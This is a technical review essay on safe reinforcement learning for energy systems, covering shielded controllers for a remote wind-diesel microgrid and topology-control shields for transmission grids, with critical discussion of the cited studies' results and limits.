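Hassani and Lambert (2024) explain in *Optimisation en temps réel des batteries pour les microréseaux éloignés* why adding wind turbines saves less fuel than one might expect. In a small network, wind quickly makes up a large share of the supply. The operator may then have to keep several diesel generators running, both to cover a drop in wind and to hold voltage and frequency steady. A battery can do both for long enough to start a generator.

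Nekoei and colleagues simulate a village with one wind turbine, two diesel generators and a 672 kWh battery. Demand ranges from 180 to 540 kW and averages 320 kW, while available wind power ranges from 0 to 400 kW and averages 272 kW. Both series come from a year of measurements in remote microgrids.

A generator burns 0.25 litres of fuel per kWh, plus 10 litres for every hour it is on, and it must produce at least 120 kW. At average demand and wind, the village is 48 kW short. A full battery can supply this for more than ten hours. A generator would burn at least 40 litres an hour instead, and its minimum output would leave 72 kW of wind power for the battery to absorb or the turbine to waste. Much of the possible fuel saving therefore depends on when both generators can be off.

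### Rules that interfere with one another

The controller decides once a minute and must follow these rules.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Warm-up | 3 minutes at 100 kW after a start |
| Cool-down | 5 minutes at 0 kW after a stop |
| Minimum run time | 30 minutes |
| Generator output | 120 to 400 kW, or up to 440 kW in an emergency |
| 48-hour average | at most 280 kW per generator, or 70 per cent of its rating |
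| Start order | generator 2 may run only while generator 1 is on |
| Equal loading | both generators run at the same percentage of their rating, except during warm-up and cool-down |
| Battery charge | 10 to 90 per cent, or down to 5 per cent in an emergency |
| Power balance | supply equals demand in every minute |

The 48-hour average comes from an international standard for generators. The start order lets the utility's existing rule-based controller take over when necessary. Equal loading makes the generators easier to run together and seems to have little downside. *Diesel genset optimization in remote microgrids* (2023), the study behind this generator model, found that the gain from having one generator carry a constant base load was negligible compared with the added complexity.

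Each rule is simple, but combining them is not. Suppose generator 1 has run at high output for two days and can now produce no more than 280 kW without exceeding its 48-hour average limit. The equal-loading rule then limits generator 2 to 280 kW as well, even if it has hardly run. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on the past 48 hours of output. The set of safe actions is also not convex, because each generator must be either off or above 120 kW. Eichelbeck and colleagues put all their constraints into a single projection, but their household had no diesel generators.

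### A shield for every unit

Nekoei and colleagues divide the network into *shielded controller units*. Each unit receives a command from above, corrects it if it breaks one of the unit's own rules, and passes the result down. The unit predicts what a command will do using a *digital twin*, a shield model that sensor readings keep up to date.

The rules determine how devices are grouped into units. Rules about the same group of devices belong in the same unit, and two units may overlap only if one contains the other. For example, the two generators already form a unit, so a rule linking the battery to generator 2 would have to go into a unit that contains the battery and both generators.

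The village needs six units on three levels. At the bottom, each generator has a unit that enforces its running times and output limits. Above these, the *genset orchestrator* enforces the start order and equal loading. The battery and the wind turbine have units on the same level as the orchestrator, although the turbine's unit has no rules. At the top, the microgrid unit receives the agent's actions and keeps supply equal to demand.

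Each minute, the agent tells the generators to start, stop or do nothing, and sets the battery's power. The power balance and a fixed preference for wind over diesel determine everything else.

Suppose the village draws 520 kW, the wind offers 60 kW, and only generator 1 is running. The agent proposes to start a generator and charge the battery at 50 kW. The microgrid unit first checks whether the start command could cause a shortage later. It then takes all 60 kW of wind and uses its digital twin to determine how much power the generators can deliver. Generator 2 is next in the start order, so it receives the command and will produce 100 kW while it warms up. Generator 1 can produce 400 kW.

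Supply is therefore 560 kW, while the village and the battery together need 570 kW. The microgrid unit reduces the battery's charging from 50 to 40 kW. If adjusting the battery had not removed the shortage, the unit would have let the generators use their overload reserve of 40 kW each. The battery's own unit then checks the 40 kW against the battery's charge level and power rating, and the orchestrator sends each generator its command. After the devices respond, their measurements travel back up and update every digital twin. Once generator 2 is warm, the battery can charge at the full 50 kW, with each generator producing 255 kW.

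The microgrid unit's digital twin has to include the shields below it. Otherwise, its predictions might include 400 kW from a generator whose own shield will allow only 280 kW. This means copying the lower twins into the higher ones, and Nekoei and colleagues warn that the number of copies could grow exponentially with the number of levels. With three levels, a complete step takes less than 0.05 seconds on a standard processor.

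Separate shields are also easier to inspect, since an engineer can check the start order without thinking about the battery. The guarantee for the whole network holds only if every local shield is correct and every digital twin is accurate.

### Nine minutes of simulation

The controller has to look ahead as well as balance supply and demand in the present minute, because a generator that has just stopped needs 5 minutes to cool down and 3 to warm up before it can produce full power again. If the wind drops in those 8 minutes, the village could run short.

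The microgrid unit therefore contains a *recovery shield*, which tests each generator command in a nine-minute simulation. The simulation carries out the agent's command in the first minute, then follows the fallback policy, which sends a start command in each of the next eight.

Demand, wind and the agent's later battery commands are all unknown. The recovery shield does not use the forecasts, so its guarantee does not depend on their accuracy. It simulates two cases instead:

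- In the worst case, demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates in the historical data, until they reach their historical extremes. The agent discharges the battery as fast as possible. The battery and generators may use their emergency reserves.
- In the constant case, demand and wind stay as they are, but the emergency reserves are unavailable.

The worst-case simulation protects the village from a shortage, and the constant-case simulation discourages commands that would use up the reserves in ordinary weather. If either predicts a shortage, the shield replaces the command with the closest one that passes both, moving from "stop" to "do nothing" and then to "start".

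For example, suppose one generator is running, demand is 350 kW and could rise by 10 kW a minute, and the wind is dying. The agent proposes to stop the generator. Over the next 8 minutes, the village would need about 51 kWh, and the generator would supply only 5 kWh of that while warming up. In the worst case, the battery would supply nearly all of the remaining 46 kWh, because the agent would discharge it even while some wind was available. Allowing for losses of 5 per cent, the battery must start with a charge of just over 12 per cent to stay above its emergency limit of 5 per cent. If the charge were 11 per cent, the shield would keep the generator running.

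This test also provides a form of recursive feasibility, because every accepted command comes with a simulated plan in which the generators start from the next minute onwards. If the agent's next proposal fails the test, the shield can follow that plan by sending the start command.

### Less fuel than the rule in use

Nekoei and colleagues trained the agent with soft actor-critic, which did better here than PPO. The agent sees the state of every device and forecasts of demand and wind for the next 7.5 hours. Its reward is

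$$r_t = -(F_t + \alpha\, d_t),$$

where $F_t$ is the fuel burned in litres, $d_t$ is battery wear and α is the weight the utility gives to wear. Wear depends on how far the charge has moved since it last changed direction. A swing of 20 per cent of capacity costs 1.11 units and a swing of 40 per cent costs 2.46, so one deep swing costs slightly more than two shallow ones.

The test covered the first ten days of each month from February to November, 100 days in all. The results for the learning agent are averages over ten training runs. The main baseline was a heuristic that reproduces a controller now in industrial use. It always keeps one generator on. It starts the other when the first has run above 90 per cent of its available power for five minutes, or immediately if the first exceeds 100 per cent. The battery charges only from surplus wind until it reaches 90 per cent, then discharges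 until it reaches 10 per cent.

The shielded agent used 24 per cent less fuel than this heuristic with similar battery wear, and no controller using the complete shield broke a constraint. The heuristic always keeps one generator on and so burns at least 960 litres a day, which makes the saving at least 230 litres a day. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Remote Microgrid Optimization with Industrial Constraints*, an earlier workshop paper (Nekoei, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2024), mentions a potential saving of millions of litres a year, which would require many villages of this size.

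The wear units are arbitrary and not calibrated to a real battery, but this probably does not favour the learning agent. The heuristic always uses the deepest swings the rules allow, so a wear model that penalised deep swings more heavily would make the heuristic look worse.

Running simple controllers behind the same shield helps separate the agent's contribution from the shield's. One controller chose its actions at random and performed poorly, so safe operation alone does not save fuel. Another always sent commands to stop the generators and discharge the battery, which burned little fuel but wore the battery heavily. A third left the battery idle and relied on the shield to control when the generators ran, which avoided wear but used more fuel than necessary. The learning agent did better because it balanced fuel use against battery wear, and changing α shifted that balance in either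 direction.

The comparison does not include a planning controller. Nekoei and colleagues argue that methods without learning struggle to control such a system in real time. But Hassani and Lambert report acceptable computing times for an optimisation that plans 48 hours ahead in one-minute steps, though their system has generators and batteries but no wind turbine. Their method assumes the forecast is correct, so it might do worse in changeable wind. Still, the planner in the Belgian test houses beat the learning agent. The village result is good evidence that the agent beats the present heuristic, but it gives little indication of how the agent would compare with a good planner.

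### Training without the recovery shield

To measure how much extra fuel the recovery shield used, the researchers removed it and left the other shields in place. The recovery shield prepares for the worst case, and with the simplest controllers it wasted fuel by keeping generators on unnecessarily. One of these controllers stopped the generators whenever it could and charged the battery from surplus wind. Without the recovery shield, it burned almost no fuel but left the village short of power many times. The industrial heuristic remained stable without the shield.

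When a penalty for shortages replaced the recovery shield during training and operation, the learning agent burned more fuel, wore the battery slightly more and still caused some shortages. Its results also varied more between training runs. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that the large penalties made the agent too cautious.

They also trained an agent with a Lagrangian method that penalized power imbalance and generator overload. This agent avoided shortages on the test days without the recovery shield, but had no guarantee of doing so on other days. It also used more fuel than the shielded agent, which may be partly because the shielded agent was not penalized for using the overload reserve when the shield allowed it. The study reports these comparisons in plots without a table of values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

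The 24 per cent saving applies only to the heuristic. The study's conclusion mentions the Lagrangian agent in the same sentence as the saving, but the results section does not mention them together. Nekoei, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2025) had also already reported the same figure in a preprint with no Lagrangian agent.

### Why a penalty made the agent cautious

The agent trained behind the recovery shield performed best without an intervention penalty. With a penalty, it kept the generators on longer, because a running generator reduces the chance of an intervention. It also charged the battery more. Nekoei and colleagues think this is because interventions are harder for the agent to predict than shortages.

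In the five-household experiment, by contrast, a penalty reduced both costs and corrections. One likely reason for the difference is that the recovery shield often guards against drops in wind that will not happen. It rejects a stop command if the battery could not carry the load through the worst drop on record, even when the forecast is for steady wind. A penalty then discourages the agent from requesting stops that would usually save fuel.

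Without a penalty for proposing "stop" too early, the agent can propose it every minute and rely on the shield to determine when stopping is safe, so it does not need to learn the exact charge level at which the worst case becomes survivable. Action aliasing probably matters less here too, at least for the generators, because there are only three commands to distinguish.

The study describes a single penalised version, without a comparison of different penalty weights, so a smaller penalty might have done less harm.

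### A worst case from one year of data

All these results come from a simulation, and its design partly explains the absence of violations. The worst case uses the fastest changes in the historical data, and the test days come from the same kind of record, a single year of measurements. If the rates and the test days come from the same year, no change on a test day can exceed the worst case. In a real village, wind could drop faster the following winter than in the worst case. The test also leaves out December and January, when demand in a northern village may be highest.

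The agent may have trained on some of the test days, because training episodes began at random times during the year and the study does not mention setting any days aside. This probably had little effect on the fuel saving, since each training run lasted 100,000 one-minute steps, or about 69 days, and so cannot have covered most of the year.

The digital twins are a larger concern because they always match the devices exactly in the simulation. Nekoei and colleagues consider this realistic because precise sensors are available. Sensors can measure a battery's present state, but the shield also has to predict how the battery will respond. In the Belgian houses, nearly empty batteries behaved in ways the shield there did not predict. The recovery shield could have the same problem, because its worst case relies on the energy between 10 and 5 per cent of charge.

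The battery may be unable to deliver all of this reserve at high power. Its control system stops the discharge when the voltage falls too far, and high current lowers the voltage, so the battery can cut off with energy still inside. Hassani and Lambert limit the charge level to prevent this at full current. The recovery shield's worst case combines a low charge with the fastest possible discharge, but the battery equation in Nekoei and colleagues' appendix uses a constant efficiency and leaves out voltage, so it cannot represent this cut-off. A test on the real battery could show how much of the emergency reserve is usable at high power.

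The fallback policy also depends on a generator starting on command. Neither simulated case includes a failed start or the sudden loss of a running generator. Nekoei and colleagues suggest adding conservative bounds where a digital twin is imperfect. An operator could do this by requiring enough battery charge for a second start attempt, but the generators would then run more often.

A nine-minute simulation may also be too short to account for the 48-hour average limit. Suppose generator 1 runs alone at 160 kW for a day and then at 400 kW for a day, which brings its average to the limit of 280 kW. As each minute at 160 kW drops out of the 48-hour window, the generator can replace it with no more than 160 kW. Because the two generators share the load equally, they can then supply only 320 kW together. If demand is 500 kW and there is no wind, the battery has to supply the other 180 kW, and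 even if it starts at 90 per cent, it falls to 10 per cent in less than three hours. By the time the shortage appears in a nine-minute simulation, starting generator 2 no longer helps. Such a shortage would be unusual and did not occur in the tests, but preventing it would require a check that looks hours ahead.

Finally, the power balance in the simulation does not model voltage or frequency within each minute. With both generators off, the battery's inverter alone would have to keep voltage and frequency steady. Hassani and Lambert confirm that batteries can do this, but an operator who wanted to keep a generator running for stability would lose part of the saving. Nekoei and colleagues do not report how many hours their agent ran the village with both generators off.

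## Switching lines in transmission grids

The agent in the remote village chose between three generator commands. In a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that links power stations to cities, a controller can also change how the lines connect, which gives it tens of thousands of options at each step. Changing these connections is called *topology control*. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) explains that it mostly relies on existing circuit breakers, which can survive tens of thousands of operations.

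The usual alternative to switching lines is redispatch, which means paying power stations to change their planned output. Relieving overloaded lines cost German grid operators 2.9 billion euros in 2024, according to Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026) in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*.

Suppose two generators each feed 90 MW into a substation, and two lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry the power to a city. Power divides between parallel lines in inverse proportion to their reactance. If the second line has twice the reactance of the first, it carries 60 MW and the first carries 120 MW, which exceeds its rating. The equipment in a substation connects to metal bars called busbars. If the substation has two, the operator can separate them and connect one generator and one line to each. Both lines then carry 90 MW, and the generators run as before. But if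 either line fails, one generator has no route to the city.

### Closeness when the options are switches

Each piece of equipment in a substation can connect to either busbar, so each additional piece roughly doubles the number of possible arrangements. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot et al., 2025) reports 55 arrangements for a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. In its larger test grids, a substation can have more than 65,000.

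A shield can reduce a battery's discharge from 60 kW to 45 kW, but it can only open or close a breaker. Safe switching actions are therefore discrete, and a quadratic program cannot search them. Squared distance in kilowatts is also meaningless for breaker settings, so a shield can instead measure the distance between two actions by counting the controls on which they differ, $\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert_0$.

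By this measure, opening line 7 is one change away from doing nothing and two changes away from opening line 12. Doing nothing is therefore the closest alternative to any proposal that operates a single switch. Opening any other line ties for second, although one might relieve an overload and another might cause a blackout. The count doesn't reflect power flows, so the shield has to simulate the candidates one at a time.

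### Simulating first, or waiting for trouble

Most researchers use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE. It calculates AC power flows, usually in five-minute steps, and disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long. It is also the platform for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces from 2019 to 2023. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes one competition in which an adversary program disconnected lines almost at random to imitate unexpected faults.

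*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) summarises how earlier agents coped with so many possible actions. One agent's policy proposes a set of actions, and a simulator filters out those that break a limit. Another agent searches through sequences of actions, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. A third acts only when a line is close to its limit.

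Marchesini and colleagues measured how much this last rule helps. Their agents did nothing while every line was below 95 per cent of its rating. A second version used these periods to return the grid to its original layout. The table shows the share of a simulated month that the grid survived under PPO with 50 possible actions.

| Test grid | PPO alone | Acts only above 95% | Also restores the layout |
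|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, random outages | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, random outages and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rule determines when the agent may act but does not check what it does, so it is not a shield. The improvement suggests that many failures came from unnecessary switching. Even so, none of the three algorithms tested kept any of the larger grids running for more than 29 per cent of the month. Training was limited to 48 hours, so longer training might improve these figures.

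### A shield that looks one step ahead

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, adds a shield that does check each action. It simulates the proposal one step ahead and accepts it if no line would exceed its rating. Otherwise, it searches a short list of corrective actions prepared in advance and executes

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a \in A(s)} \lVert \tilde a - a\rVert_0,$$

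the safe action with the fewest changes from the proposal.

In the appendix, Malik describes a simpler shield that replaces every rejected action with doing nothing and sets the limit at 98 per cent instead of 100. The agent there can only do nothing or open a single line. This makes doing nothing the closest alternative to every proposed action, so both shields make the same correction whenever doing nothing is safe. They differ when doing nothing would leave a line overloaded, which is when the correction matters most.

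Malik tested the shield on Grid2Op's 14-substation grid, in episodes of at most 200 steps, or just under 17 hours. Some tests included a forced line outage. One of the agents had two levels. A learned policy chose goals for the layout, and a lower level carried them out. The peak loading in the table is the highest loading on any line during an episode, averaged over 30 normal episodes or 20 with an outage.

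| Conditions | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Agent without shield | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| Normal | Agent with shield | 187.6 | 89% | – |
| Normal | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% | – |
| Line outage | Agent without shield | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| Line outage | Agent with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Two-level agent with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

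The shield clearly helped the ordinary agent, especially after an outage. The two-level agent did much better still and needed the shield only once every four episodes, so most of that further improvement seems to come from the policy. However, there was no outage test of the two-level agent without a shield.

### Why overloads still occurred

Malik claims that the shield makes safety a "runtime invariant", a property that holds at every step whatever the policy proposes. The results contradict this, because peak loading under the ordinary agent averaged 114 per cent after an outage with the shield active.

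An outage can overload a line before the agent has proposed any action for the shield to check. The shield can also obstruct the recovery. Suppose an outage leaves a line at 110 per cent of its limit, and the agent proposes a switching action that would lower this to 104 per cent. The shield rejects the action because the line would still be over its limit. If the shield has no safe alternative on its list, or always falls back on doing nothing, the line stays at 110 per cent. A better rule for such cases would be to choose the action with the smallest predicted violation, as voltage shields can.

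The random controller's episodes ended after about half the possible steps, even though all its actions had to pass the shield. Malik does not give the causes, but another weakness of the shield is that a series of individually acceptable actions can leave a grid in a dangerous state. Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 130 MW, supply a city with 240 MW. Opening one raises the load on each of the others from 80 to 120 MW, or 92 per cent of its rating, so the shield allows it. If demand then rises to 270 MW, both remaining lines are overloaded at 135 MW. Closing the open line would relieve them, but Grid2Op imposes a waiting period before a disconnected line can be reconnected, and Malik's appendix lists no action that closes a line.

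A one-step check therefore doesn't guarantee recursive feasibility. Malik leaves longer simulations to future work. These are now easier because the 2023 competition grid provides forecasts 12 steps (one hour) ahead. Earlier grids provided only one step, according to Grid2Op's *Available environments*. A shield could use that hour the way the village's shield used its nine minutes, with a fallback policy that restores the original layout one substation at a time.

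### The larger test grid

Malik also ran agents trained on the 14-substation grid on a larger one without retraining them. The paper describes the larger grid as having 59 lines and 37 loads in one passage and 118 buses in another. Grid2Op lists it with 36 substations, 59 lines and 37 loads, as part of a 118-substation grid. The word "large" in its name refers to the amount of data, about 250 simulated years instead of 50. The larger grid therefore has about two and a half times as many substations as the training grid, not the eight times that the figure of 118 suggests.

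| Controller on the 36-substation grid | Steps survived | Peak loading | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Two-level agent, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

The shield helped the two-level agent, lowering its peak loading from 98 to 87 per cent. But every controller survived all 200 steps, so the test was too easy to show whether the shield prevents failures. The ordinary agent without a shield did almost as well as the complete system, which undermines Malik's conclusion that such agents are insufficient.

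Malik also does not state how many episodes these averages cover, giving only a general rule of five and 20 or 30 for particular tests. A separate table lists 10.0 rejected actions for what appears to be the same shielded two-level agent, and the manuscript contains a leftover instruction to replace its figures. The results need to be replicated independently before anyone relies on them.

### Preparing for the loss of any one line

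A grid operator must keep every line below its rating and also ensure that the grid can withstand the failure of any single component, a rule called *N-1 security*. In the example with three lines, the grid meets this rule at first, because losing one line leaves 120 MW on each of the others. After the agent has opened one line, losing another puts all 240 MW on a line rated at 130 MW. Malik's shield would approve that switching action because it simulates only the current grid, without further failures. *RL2Grid* tests the rule only partly, by disconnecting random lines during an episode, and Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future test grids include a check of every possible failure.

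A full check multiplies the computation because it simulates each candidate action under every failure case. The larger of the two grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied has 752 failure cases, so a shield that compared 20 candidate actions would need about 15,000 simulations. One processor could finish them within a five-minute step only if each simulation took no more than 20 milliseconds.

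A neural network can reduce the number of simulations. Dogoulis and Cordy trained one to predict the highest line loading after each action. When a line approaches its limit, their method keeps the 512 actions with the lowest predicted loading, and the policy chooses among them. On a grid with 36 substations and almost 67,000 actions, the method took 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 184 for a controller that simulated the candidates, and earned 95 per cent as much reward. On a grid with 118 substations, it kept the grid running for an average of 435 of 2,017 steps, compared with 113 for ordinary PPO and 718 for an agent adapted from a competition winner. Each average covers only five test episodes.

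The method does not simulate the chosen action before executing it, so a wrong prediction goes unnoticed. A shield could use the network to narrow down the candidate actions and then simulate the few that remain, including their N-1 cases.

### What grid operators are testing

Westerbeck and colleagues have built a similar tool without a learning agent. It searches for better layouts on a graphics processor using the simpler DC power-flow equations, which lets it evaluate tens of thousands of candidates per second. This is still a tiny sample, because even a few changes can be combined in more than 10¹⁹ ways on the larger grid. The tool then checks the most promising candidates with the full AC equations. It simulates the 20 worst failures first to discard poor candidates early, then runs the complete N-1 analysis on the remaining candidates.

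The whole process takes less than 15 minutes, including seven minutes to load the grid data. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to choose a layout, and those in Belgium aim to finish within 30. Planners at two European grid operators are now evaluating the tool.

The tool handles two of the problems with Malik's shield differently. A candidate layout does not have to remove every overload, because redispatch can deal with the rest afterwards. The tool can therefore recommend a layout that lowers a line's loading from 110 to 104 per cent. It also rules out layouts in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid, as in the example with two generators. It leaves short-circuit currents and dynamic stability for the operators to check.

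The tool also measures distance from the grid's normal layout, whereas a shield measures it from the agent's proposal. It counts disconnected lines, split substations and reassigned equipment, and keeps the best layout it finds for each combination of these counts. For one historical hour on the smaller grid, 133 layouts passed the AC stage, so planners could choose between cautious and more ambitious changes. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses similar criteria for a whole day, weighing line loading under N-1 conditions against the number of switching actions, the distance from the normal layout and the time spent away from it. Distance from the normal layout is probably a better measure for a shield too, because operators know that layout well, and closeness to an agent's proposal is only useful if the proposal was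 good.

*Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut*, a 2026 study with the German grid operators, optimised 71 historical days hour by hour. Changing the grid's layout reduced simulated redispatch by about 7 per cent, and each hour took a median of 34 minutes to compute. The comparison is with no layout changes at all, so the saving over what operators already achieve by hand is unknown. The model also omits some operating rules, and a person still has to review its proposals.

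Both tools use optimisation or search instead of a shielded learning agent. Su and colleagues note that real-world tests of safe reinforcement learning are rare and mostly take place in low-risk settings such as buildings.

### Limits as a cost to be learned

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, give up hard constraints altogether. They argue that strict limits hamper exploration, because the agent learns only that an action was unacceptable and not by how much, and so becomes too cautious. They replace the limits with a cost,

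$$C_t = \alpha_v C_t^v + \alpha_l C_t^l,$$

where $C_t^v$ is the share of nodes with a voltage outside the permitted range, $C_t^l$ is the share of overloaded lines, and the two α are weights. A second critic learns to predict future costs, and training penalises the policy when the prediction exceeds a set tolerance.

At regular intervals during training, a language model reviews recorded decisions that earned a low reward and suggests alternatives. The simulator tests each suggestion, and the result is added to the training record alongside the original decision. This process raised training time from about 5 to 35 hours, but the finished agent runs without the language model.

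One baseline is ACE, an earlier method in which a language model suggests actions without considering safety. Another uses one-step simulations to find corrective actions for the training record.

| Training method | 36 substations: steps survived | Steps with an overload | 118 substations: steps survived | Steps with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 518 | 2.49% | 92 | 1.03% |
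| One-step simulation | 514 | 0.45% | 69 | 0.94% |
| ACE | 619 | 1.38% | 190 | 0.85% |
| ACE with learned safety cost | 684 | 1.50% | 271 | 0.49% |
| Full method | 1,028 | 0.82% | 357 | 0.42% |

The full method kept both grids running longest, but the larger one still collapsed after an average of 30 hours. Adding the learned cost to ACE nearly halved the overload rate on the larger grid but slightly raised it on the smaller one. One-step simulation gave the lowest overload rate on the smaller grid but did not keep it running longer, so preventing immediate overloads does not ensure that a grid survives.

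The survival figure for the smaller grid is also puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues say the test episodes there last 864 steps, yet report an average of 1,028. They list a maximum of 2,016 steps in their settings, so some episodes may have been longer. Their month-by-month charts show far better results, with the grid running for nearly the whole week, but at least the daily charts use weeks in which the agent performed best.

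The objection to hard limits applies less to a shield that simulates actions. The simulation predicts how heavily each line would be loaded, so training can penalise a rejected action more if it would load a line to 140 per cent of its capacity than if it would load it to 104 per cent. Akter and Nazaripouya used simulated violations in this way for voltage control. Learned costs can also fail badly. On the smallest grid tested by Marchesini and colleagues, agents trained using PPO with a Lagrangian method controlled the grid poorly and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without constraints.
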